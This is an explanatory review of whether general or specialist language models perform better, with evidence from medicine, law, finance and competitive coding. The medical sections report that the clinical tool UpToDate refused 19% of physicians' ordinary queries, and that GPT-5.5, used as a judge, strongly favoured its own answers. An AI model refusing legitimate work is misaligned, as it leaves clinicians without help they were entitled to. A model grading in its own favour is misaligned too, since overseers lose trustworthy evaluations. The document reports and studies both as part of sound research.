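The music results are the best evidence that general text can help regardless of its content. When Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a specialist dataset alone, its performance on unseen examples began to worsen after about five passes because it was memorising the data. When the same data was mixed with general text, the model could train on it dozens of times. Even after 33 repetitions of the music, a model overfitted less during fine-tuning than one that had not trained on the music before. Web pages contain little that would help a model learn symbolic notation, so much of this benefit may come from diluting the music data rather than from the content of the pages. Baek and colleagues did not test this directly by replacing the web pages with equally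 varied text that has nothing useful in it.

Once a model has trained on plenty of general text, adding a different kind of general text doesn't seem to help. Liu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on one of five data mixtures before fine-tuning them on Python. The mixture with code reduced their loss from 2.174 to 1.888. The mixtures with mathematics, instructions, general knowledge and higher-quality web pages changed it by no more than 0.001. For school maths problems, the mathematics mixture reduced the loss by 0.091 and the code mixture by only 0.015. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the gains came from the kind of data, not the amount.

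Language skill is harder to separate from the rest, because almost any text that teaches English also teaches some facts. PubMedBERT suggests that billions of words from a single field can teach a model enough English for simple reading tasks. General text should matter more for language when a field has only a few million words, or when its documents look nothing like the questions people ask.

In a medical fine-tuning experiment in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained on 10 million tokens of 67.7% general instructions and 32.3% medical questions did better on medical tests than one trained on the same number of tokens of medical questions alone. The medical questions all came from PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts in a fixed style. The general instructions probably gave the model practice with more varied requests,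 and medical questions from other sources might have done that just as well.

The best evidence that reasoning itself can carry over from one field to another comes from code, although it runs in the opposite direction from the rest of this section. Instead of asking whether general text helps with coding, researchers asked whether code helps with ordinary language. In Aryabumi and colleagues' experiment, code replaced text while the total stayed at 200 billion tokens. These are the changes relative to the model with no code:

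| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4% better | 3.4% worse |
| 75% | about the same | 31% worse |
| 100% | 18.3% worse | 86% worse |

The model with 25% code had seen less ordinary English and did worse on questions about facts, but its reasoning scores still improved. It had no extra training data either, so code most likely contains something useful for reasoning, perhaps because a program has to keep track of values and conditions exactly. The gain was larger when the researchers trained a model mostly on code first and then mostly on text. That model's reasoning scores were 8.8% higher than those of a model trained only on text for the same number of tokens. The pattern was similar in models with 2.8 billion parameters.

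Earlier and later work mostly agrees. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that a 2.6-billion-parameter model did better on most reasoning tasks when its pretraining included code, even though most of the tasks did not involve programming. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Python could replace up to half of the text without lowering scores on language tasks. Python also greatly improved the model's ability to track where people and objects are in a story, though this improvement was less clear when the text already contained some code. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which compared many existing models instead of training new ones, puts the best share of code for language tasks at 15–25%.

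These models are small by current standards, and a gain of a few percent on general reasoning tests doesn't show better legal or medical judgment. But the results suggest that a model can learn the reasoning a field uses from text outside that field, without also gaining broad knowledge of the world. As the share of code in the training data rose, knowledge of facts fell throughout, while reasoning scores held up until code made up three-quarters of the data. A developer who wanted a legal model that reasons well but knows little trivia could try training it on law and code, with only as much general text as it needs to understand its clients, though none of these experiments tested that mix.

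## Medical models compared with general models

Most of the experiments on training data used small models and simple tests. Comparisons of finished medical systems with finished general ones come closer to professional work, but their results conflict. In June 2026, one study found that general models beat the clinical chatbot OpenEvidence, and another found the opposite. Neither tested medical expertise without broad language ability, because OpenEvidence is a language model with medical additions.

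### Exam scores in 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2 was the leading specialist model on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain*, a review, says that models like Med-PaLM 2 gain medical knowledge from focused training on biomedical text rather than from sheer scale. But Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning PaLM 2, its main general model at the time, so the medical training was added to a model that already had scale.

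Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tried to match Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-4, a general model, without changing any of GPT-4's parameters. Their method, Medprompt, changes only the text that the model receives and the number of times it answers:

1. For each exam question, a program finds similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt.
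2. The prompt also includes reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier for those similar questions, as worked examples.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer counts.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites this result to show that prompting alone can match or exceed medical fine-tuning on standard tests. The result is weaker evidence about whether medical fine-tuning is useful, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were different models and GPT-4 might have improved with medical training too.

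Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from, chose the best prompt for each model separately, and counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%, so medical training made a model worse about three times as often as it made it better. The study of medical jargon described earlier also found that a medically fine-tuned model was weaker than its general counterpart.

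One likely reason is that the medical models were trained on public biomedical text, much of which was probably already in their parent models' training data. If so, the result is weak evidence about the effect of training on text that isn't in general models' training data, such as a hospital's private records.

### General models against two clinical products

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions using medical sources. Products like these usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library of guidelines, journal articles and expert summaries, then gives the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, who wanted to know whether the medical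 library makes the answers better. He noted that the search can fetch the wrong references.

Oermann's group posted its first results in December 2025, in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared the two products with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 items from two public tests, and the general models scored higher. The version that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026 used newer general models and added a third test.

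The study took 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, where language models grade the answers against criteria that physicians helped write. The last 100, called Real Clinical Queries, were questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's private version of GPT during ordinary work. On these, the researchers also tested the AI summary that appears above Google's search results, because doctors routinely see it.

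The MedQA and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The other scores come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies.

| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real Clinical Queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
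| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models did better on all three tests, but the margins varied a lot. On MedQA, Claude scored 0.6 percentage points higher than OpenEvidence, a difference of three questions out of 500. On HealthBench, every general model scored more than 14 points higher than both clinical products.

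Twelve US physicians marked the answers to the real queries without knowing which system had written them. Three of them, assigned at random, scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and flagged any harmful or invented content. All 12 ranked the general models above the clinical products, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although at least 89% of their marks were within a point of each other.

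No system produced significantly more harmful or invented content than the others. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, while most of the other systems refused 1–3%. OpenEvidence scored lowest for clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

The physicians' written comments only partly support that conclusion. The researchers sorted the comments on low-scoring answers by type of error. OpenEvidence accounted for 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers but only 4 of the 20 factual errors. But it also accounted for 12 of the 33 omissions of safety-critical information, more than any other system. These counts are rough, because comments were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards.

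### The dispute over contaminated tests

MedQA and HealthBench are public, so their questions and answers may be in the large amounts of web text used to train general models. One of the journal's reviewers said the claim that general models were superior had no firm basis unless the paper addressed this. The same reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that one of its models had graded all the answers, and that another had scored highest. A second reviewer added that any given public test is more likely to be in a newer model's training data, so these tests partly measure how recent a model is.

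The researchers replied mainly by adding the Real Clinical Queries. They argued that no model could have trained on these questions because NYU Langone had never made them public. The general models still won. The researchers also replaced the single grader on HealthBench with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer pointed out that this was still partly circular, since these were the same three general models being tested. The researchers then agreed to treat the physicians' marks as the primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

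That reply deals well with contamination, but it doesn't make the two public tests more reliable. Those tests also have a timing problem, since the researchers collected the clinical products' answers between September and November 2025 and the general models' answers in February 2026. The comparison on the real queries was fairer in this respect because every system answered in February. In both comparisons, the researchers had to type questions into the clinical products' websites by hand, while software sent the same questions directly to the general models. Hidden instructions or length limits on the websites may have affected the answers.

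OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the study and apologise publicly, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the study had compared a model that had all the test answers in its training data with one whose developers had chosen to leave them out. This objection applies to MedQA and HealthBench, but not to the unpublished queries. OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had not been open about how they selected those queries, and that NYU doctors were developing a clinical model of their own.

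The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann told Spichak that his group stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal required. A conflict of interest would justify checking the study carefully, but the physicians didn't know which system had written each answer, so bias would have had to enter mainly through the choice of questions, physicians or marking scheme.

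UpToDate objected more to the study's size and design. It criticised the small sample, which outsiders could not reproduce, and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for judging the answers. The researchers had published their marking scheme and some sample questions, but not the full set of questions. In September, a letter in the same journal questioned how widely the conclusions applied, given the limits of the tests, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

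Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak she found the real queries the most compelling part of it. She also thought the marking scheme would favour general models because they write more fluently. If she is right, some of their lead reflects how pleasant their answers were to read, though clarity matters to a busy doctor.

### A second study with the opposite result

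Three days after *Nature Medicine* published the study, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. Less than two weeks later, Palmer reports, they had posted *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, which has not been peer reviewed. OpenEvidence supplied 620 questions from its own users, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. None of the authors were affiliated with the company. They set their statistical analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which.

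The study asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties. Its main measure is the win difference between two systems $A$ and $B$:

$$\Delta_{A,B}=P(A\succ B)-P(B\succ A)$$

Here $P(A\succ B)$ is the share of comparisons in which physicians preferred $A$'s answer, and ties count for neither side. If they preferred $A$ in 45% of cases and $B$ in 20%, the win difference is 25 points. The table shows each system's average win difference against the other three.

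| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

Familiarity with OpenEvidence explains only some of its lead. Its win difference for accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and 22.6 among those without one. It also led on questions from HealthBench, by a smaller 14.1 points. Selection bias is harder to rule out, because the company emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.2% completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

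Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies. It beat OpenEvidence on NYU's questions in February and lost to it in June, so a change in the general models can't explain the reversal. OpenEvidence may have improved in those four months. The marking also differed, since NYU's physicians scored answers one at a time and weren't matched to questions in their specialty.

But the choice of questions may matter most. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions from OpenEvidence were far longer. Each study took its questions from users of one type of system, and that type performed better. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If other doctors divide their questions in a similar way, each study may have favored one type of system by using the kind of questions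 it handles best.

The second study also gives a reason to distrust HealthBench scores, which are assigned by AI models. The researchers asked the three general models to judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but the combined panel's full ranking had almost no correlation with the physicians' ranking (−0.067 on average, where 1 would be an identical order). The problem may be less severe in HealthBench because its graders follow detailed criteria, which these judges didn't have.

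### Other tests of safety and use of evidence

Palmer also describes NOHARM, a safety test with more than 1,000 questions from real requests for specialists' advice. Its developers, a research network called ARISE, counted how often each system made a severe, potentially harmful error. All the systems made such errors, most often by leaving out a critical recommendation. Four clinical products, including OpenEvidence, made them in 2.9–5.4% of cases, and general models in 8.9–24.6%.

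This is probably the best evidence that medical products can be better than general ones at something important. ARISE is independent of the companies, and the worst clinical product did better than the best general model. But the companies chose whether to take part, and UpToDate is absent from the results. Like the other studies, NOHARM compared complete products, so it doesn't show whether the advantage came from medical training, the library or instructions to be thorough.

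Medical systems also took the first two places in Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. The benchmark has 1,536 items in Chinese. Answers earn points for meeting criteria that physicians linked to published evidence, but an answer with a dangerous error gets no points. The medical model Baichuan-M4 scored 0.563 out of 1, OpenEvidence scored 0.449, and Kimi-K3, the best of eight general models, scored 0.446.

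The ranking depended heavily on the type of question. OpenEvidence came first when systems had to work out from a laboratory report what was wrong, but seventh when the question stated the problem. Baichuan-M4 was best of the ten at matching a laboratory report to the right medical rule and naming a source, but worst at picking out the relevant information and at recommending what to do. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the best recommendations. Zhao and colleagues draw no conclusion about medical systems as a class, because they tested only two and had to use OpenEvidence through its website.

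By contrast, the leading systems now differ little in factual recall. All ten in that study answered at least 311 of 319 questions about medical guidelines correctly. In its own test of a newer model called Darwin, OpenEvidence reported a perfect score on 660 MedQA questions, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Judging by their scores, the three general models in the same test each missed between two and six questions. A company choosing a medical model can learn very little from differences that small.

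### What the product comparisons leave untested

Both clinical products are language models at their core, according to the *Peer Review File*. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers worried that the study's original title would make readers think language models had beaten some other kind of software. The companies that make the products do not disclose their base models or how they were trained, so the researchers said they couldn't definitively explain why the clinical products did worse.

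The two products also have much of the general ability that a narrow system would lack. They can interpret a doctor's question in ordinary English, find the relevant passages in a guideline and write a coherent reply. The general models could search the web during both studies, so they had access to at least some of the medical literature. The studies therefore compared two ways of adding medical information to a broad language model.

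This limits what either result can show about whether expert models need general reasoning and knowledge. If OpenEvidence won, it would probably still be relying on general pretraining, and if it lost, the cause might be an older base model or a confusing layout. A hospital choosing a product to buy can still use these results if its doctors ask similar questions.

### Lang1 and predictions from hospital records

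NYU Langone's model, Lang1, is a better test of what medical data adds, because its developers trained it from scratch. Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Generalist foundation models are not clinical enough for hospital operations*. The largest version has 7 billion parameters. Its training data contained 80 billion tokens of clinical text from the hospital system's records and 627 billion tokens from the web.

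The researchers tested Lang1 on five predictions that hospitals make from patients' notes:

- whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days
- whether the patient will die within 30 days
- how long the patient will stay
- which other illnesses the patient has, for the coded record
- whether an insurer will refuse to pay

They measured performance by AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not:

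$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x^{+})>s(x^{-})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the model's risk score, $x^{+}$ is a patient who had the outcome and $x^{-}$ is one who did not. Guessing would give 50%.

Without fine-tuning, both the general and the specialised models did badly at every task except predicting deaths. Their scores on the other four tasks ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%, so some were worse than guessing. Training on billions of words of hospital notes had not by itself taught Lang1 to make these predictions.

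After fine-tuning on the tasks, a 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64–6.75 points. It also beat general models up to 671 times its size without fine-tuning by 1.66–23.66 points. The first comparison is more informative because all the models in it were fine-tuned. It suggests that training on clinical records can improve performance more than a very large increase in size.

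These tasks suit a specialist model unusually well. The notes are free text, but the possible outputs are fixed and the hospital later records what happened, so developers have thousands of examples with known answers. The information is also private. A model can learn what heart failure is from web text, but not how NYU Langone's doctors abbreviate it or which of their claims insurers tend to refuse. Some of Lang1's advantage may therefore come from knowledge of one hospital system, although Jiang and colleagues report that its abilities also carried over to another system's records.

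Most of Lang1's training was still general, with 627 billion of its 707 billion training tokens (about 89%) coming from the web. Its success is evidence that a small model with broad training and the right private data can beat a much larger general model at a well-defined task. We don't know from this result how Lang1 would have done if trained only on the 80 billion clinical tokens, or whether it could answer a patient's question.

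The *Nature Medicine* researchers cited Lang1 as the opposing view but did not treat these results as contradicting their own. They limited their conclusion to particular tasks. According to TechTarget, they also suggested that hospitals build models from their own data and use general models alongside them for less sensitive work.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* explains why comparing available products can't settle whether medical training works. Apart from MedGemma-27B, which often came second, the medical models in that study did no better than several general ones. But the models also differed in design, age and amount of training, so the researchers warned against concluding that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

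A fair test would start with two copies of the same base model, which would also make them the same size. One copy would get further training on medical text. The other should get an equal amount of further training on general text, because otherwise any improvement might come from the extra training and not from its medical content. The researchers would then test each copy with and without the same medical library. If $S(m,r)$ is the average score, with $m=1$ for medical training and $r=1$ for access to the library, the benefit of medical training is

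$$S(1,0)-S(0,0)\ \text{ without the library, and }\ S(1,1)-S(0,1)\ \text{ with it.}$$

The two values could be very different. In *MedMeta*, MedGemma significantly outscored its parent model only when both worked from memory. A hospital that already had a good medical library might therefore gain little from paying for a medically trained model.

Researchers should choose the questions as carefully as the models. The questions should be unpublished and come from users of both clinical and general systems. Researchers should put equal effort into each model's prompts, collect all the answers at about the same time, and have specialists mark them without knowing which model wrote them. They should also control for answer length. In the study of OpenEvidence users' questions, every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, including GPT-5.5, which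 did worst overall. The NYU researchers decided against matching answers by length because length is part of what a doctor sees. That makes sense for a buyer comparing products, but it makes it harder to tell whether one model knows more medicine.

Even in this test, every model would have had broad pretraining. To find out whether medical expertise needs it, researchers would have to train models of the same size from scratch on the same total number of tokens, with the share of general text ranging from something like Lang1's 89% down to zero. Medical text is limited, so models trained on little general text might have to repeat the medical text, which the researchers would need to account for. Every model would then get the same fine-tuning and the same library. The tests should include patients' own messages as well as hospital records, because a model might predict readmissions accurately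 and still not understand why a patient skipped her water tablets before a long coach trip.

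## Legal, financial and coding models compared with general models

The medical studies compared products at a single moment. In law, results from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, cover about two years, so they also show what happened as general models improved. Harvey first paid for a specially trained model, then adopted a range of general ones, and is now training specialised models again. Harvey or its partners produced most of the legal figures, using tests that Harvey designed, and had a product to promote each time.

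### Harvey's case-law model

OpenAI's customer story *Harvey* says that Harvey's founders started with a general model, GPT-3. They had it answer landlord and tenant questions from Reddit, and attorneys said they would have sent 86 out of 100 answers to a client unedited. Research into past court decisions was harder. Harvey tried fine-tuning general models and connecting them to a document search, and decided that the models reasoned well but didn't know enough law.

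OpenAI and Harvey trained a custom version of GPT-4 on case law, the record of past court decisions. They started with Delaware, expanded to the whole United States, and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. Attorneys from ten of the largest law firms compared its answers with GPT-4's on the same questions and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time.

Both models came from GPT-4, so the comparison avoids one problem that affected the medical products. But Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg said the lawyers usually preferred the custom model because its answers were longer and more complete. Longer answers also won more often in the study of OpenEvidence's users. The result is decent evidence that legal data improved GPT-4 for legal research, though the 97% may overstate the improvement.

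### General models catch up on BigLaw Bench

In August 2024, Harvey published BigLaw Bench, a test based on the time entries that lawyers write to bill their clients. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) gives two examples. One task asks for board resolutions approving the hiring of a lawyer who is related to a company officer. The other provides five trial exhibits and asks for a chronology and a list of contradictions. Harvey's lawyers wrote a marking scheme for each task, which gives points for meeting requirements and takes them away for errors such as invented facts:

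$$\text{answer score}=\frac{\text{points for requirements met}-\text{points lost for errors}}{\text{total points available}}$$

Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* reports that Harvey's system scored 74% and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest general model, scored 61%. Harvey's system supported 68% of its correct statements with an accurate source, while GPT-4o supported 24%. When Harvey instructed general models to give sources, they tended to invent them. Harvey had designed its product to cite documents, so this larger gap may reflect the product's software as much as any legal training.

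General models then improved quickly on the same test:

| Date of report | System | BigLaw Bench answer score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% |
| August 2024 | Harvey's own system | 74% |
| August 2025 | o3 | 84.13% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 89.22% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 91% |

The 2025 scores come from Harvey, and Artificial Lawyer published them in *GPT-5 Tops Harvey's BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025). The last score comes from a customer's comment in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4.

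Harvey (2025) announced in May that it would add general models from Anthropic and Google to the OpenAI models it already used. It reported that seven models now beat its original system on BigLaw Bench. Harvey had adapted its software to each model, so they had some specialised help. But it said that general models had become better at basic legal reasoning, which freed it to work on other things, such as carrying out tasks and using a law firm's own knowledge. By February 2026, Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) put the leading base models' scores at 90%, up from 60% for the 2024 generation.

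Some of this improvement was in legal knowledge. One task asks a model to separate statements that are not hearsay from hearsay that a US federal court would admit anyway. Many early models confused the two groups or reversed them, while most recent ones get them right, especially if they can search the web. General models have therefore picked up some of the kind of knowledge that Harvey once thought required a custom model.

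However, the comparison is between a specialist from 2024 and general models from 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't show how well a newer model would do with the same case-law training. BigLaw Bench also leaves out much of what lawyers do. Harvey said in 2024 that the test concentrated on tasks that models of the time could do or should be able to do, and that many other legal tasks were far beyond those models.

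### Harvey returns to training its own models

Harvey's newer test, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), is harder. It has more than 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. For each task, the model gets a folder of documents and has to produce a finished piece of work, such as a memo on the risks of an acquisition. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion for that task.

In June 2026, Harvey's partner Applied Compute used reinforcement learning to train GLM-5.1 on these tasks. GLM-5.1 is an open-weight general model, meaning its developer has published the parameters and other companies can train it further. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that the share of criteria the model met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, higher than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. The share of the 180 test tasks it completed rose from 5.9% (about 11 tasks) to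 12.6% (about 23), second to Opus 4.8.

A model can meet 91% of the criteria and still fail most tasks because each task has so many. The test set has about 56 criteria per task. If a model's chance of meeting each one were 0.913, independently of the rest, its chance of completing a typical task would be only

$$0.913^{56}\approx 0.006.$$

The real rate was about 20 times higher, so the model's mistakes must have been concentrated in some tasks.

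GLM-5.1 mostly learned better work habits rather than law. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that it met 243 more criteria by being more exact (for example, by no longer rounding 1.9 to 2 in the middle of a calculation), another 185 by reliably producing the finished document, and 70 by inventing less. An accountant's assistant would need these habits too. The training fixed weaknesses in how a general model worked, unlike training that adds 10 billion tokens of court decisions.

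Harvey's own model, Tenet, produced a similar result in August. Harvey and another partner trained it from Kimi K3, also a general open-weight model, using about 1,750 practice tasks. Tenet completed almost twice as many LAB tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points, and came second overall. Its scores on tests of legal knowledge stayed about the same. Tenet had learned more than how to pass LAB, because it also beat Kimi K3 on two other companies' tests of legal work that it had not trained on.

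On one of those tests, Kimi K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5% just from running in Harvey's software instead of the test's own. That 8.7-point increase is larger than many of the gaps people use to rank models.

Specialisation helped most with merger diligence, where a lawyer searches a company's files for risks before a client buys it. A single LAB diligence task contains up to 80 million tokens of documents. Harvey reports that no general model or ready-made coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria. The company then built software in which a lead model searches the files and delegates reading to helper models. In a later experiment, Harvey trained a general model, Qwen3.5-122B, to be the lead model, and its score on 50 unseen sets of files rose from 29.9% to 63.0%. This before-and-after comparison is more reliable than comparing 63.0% with 43.8%, because the general models in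 the earlier test did not have the delegation software.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal databases, adapted the general model Qwen3.5-397B for law, tax and journalism. Training raised the model's average over ten legal tests from 73.3 to 78.4. That matched two of the best general models, Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.3 and GLM-5.2 at 78.1, but wasn't a clear lead over them. The computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000, although the company puts the whole project at about $40 million.

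Cost is a better reason to specialise. In a test by Fireworks AI, which sells model training, a fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 completed 15 of 100 LAB tasks for $84, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 14 for $954. The one-task difference means very little, but the fine-tuned model cost less than a tenth as much, which would matter to a law firm.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

An older example, from finance, has less specialised software around the models. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch. Its training collection held 363 billion tokens of financial text (51%) and 345 billion of general text (49%), and Bloomberg used 569 billion of the total. The general half included books, Wikipedia, computer code and legal opinions. Even the financial half was fairly broad, since 298 billion of its tokens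 came from web pages on sites with financially relevant information.

Bloomberg wanted a model that excelled at finance and was no worse than other models at other tasks. Wu and colleagues cited earlier specialist models as evidence that general models could not replace them, and BloombergGPT beat existing models on financial tasks by a wide margin.

GPT-4 came out the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared the two that year, using the scores that Bloomberg had reported. They also included models that other researchers had trained for each individual task:

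| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging opinions in news and short posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering linked questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

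The first four rows give F1 scores, which penalise both wrong answers and missed ones, and the last gives the percentage of correct answers.

GPT-4's biggest advantage over the models trained for one task was on the task in the last row, which requires several steps of arithmetic and reasoning. A question might ask how fast profits grew, and the next might depend on the answer. Financial experts got 89.4% of these questions right, and people with no financial training got 46.9%, slightly better than BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT could not do the calculations reliably even after training on hundreds of billions of tokens of financial text.

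Financial specialisation doesn't explain BloombergGPT's one win over GPT-4 either. GPT-NeoX, an older and smaller general model, scored 61.0 at finding names, about the same as BloombergGPT. The best result came from a conditional random field, a statistical method far simpler than a language model that labels each word in a sentence. It easily beat GPT-4 at this closed task, scoring 82.7 after training on similar agreements. But the system was narrow, since it scored only 17.2 after training on a general collection of labelled text.

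Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and ChatGPT may have beaten BloombergGPT because they were larger. They also think training on human feedback helps a model answer questions. The results therefore don't separate the effect of breadth from the effects of size and human-feedback training. They are also dated, since GPT-4 and ChatGPT are both more than three years old.

### A contest specialist against o3

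OpenAI's comparison from 2025 is more informative because one company built all the systems and described how they differed. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) starts with o1, a general model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI continued this training on difficult programming problems and added a procedure designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school students. The resulting system, o1-ioi, worked as follows:

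1. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem.
2. It also wrote test inputs, ran the programs on them and grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs.
3. It scored each group, using a learned measure of quality and subtracting points for failed tests.
4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit that human contestants had.

The later model o3 did not use this procedure. OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning and let it find its own methods. These are the ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests:

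| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The coding model o1-ioi scored 541 points higher than o1. Extra training on programming added 134 of those points. The rest, about three-quarters of the gain, came from a method that engineers had carefully designed for the contest to select among the model's programs.

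At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, and it scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. On some problems, o3 also wrote a slow but simple program and checked its faster one against it. The model had learned to do this without anyone building the check in, although the check resembles part of what engineers designed for o1-ioi.

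The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of general versus specialised training, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and the version of o3 that attempted the Olympiad problems had newer training data. A version of o1-ioi built on o3 might have done even better. Later work suggests that procedures like o1-ioi's remain useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) similarly generated, grouped and ranked programs to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model from OpenAI.

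### Coding models in 2026

Unlike contest problems, most software work is not a closed task. On ordinary programming, coding models were still competitive with the best general models at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment* reports that in February GPT-5.3-Codex beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 12 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands.

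OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialist coding model, as combining the coding ability of its previous coding model with the reasoning and professional knowledge of its general model, GPT-5.2. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, says OpenAI included the reasoning and knowledge because they are very useful for coding.

A month later, OpenAI put the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex into its next general model, GPT-5.4. The two performed about equally well at coding. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 scored 75.1% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%. At least at OpenAI, a separate coding model no longer gave much of an advantage.

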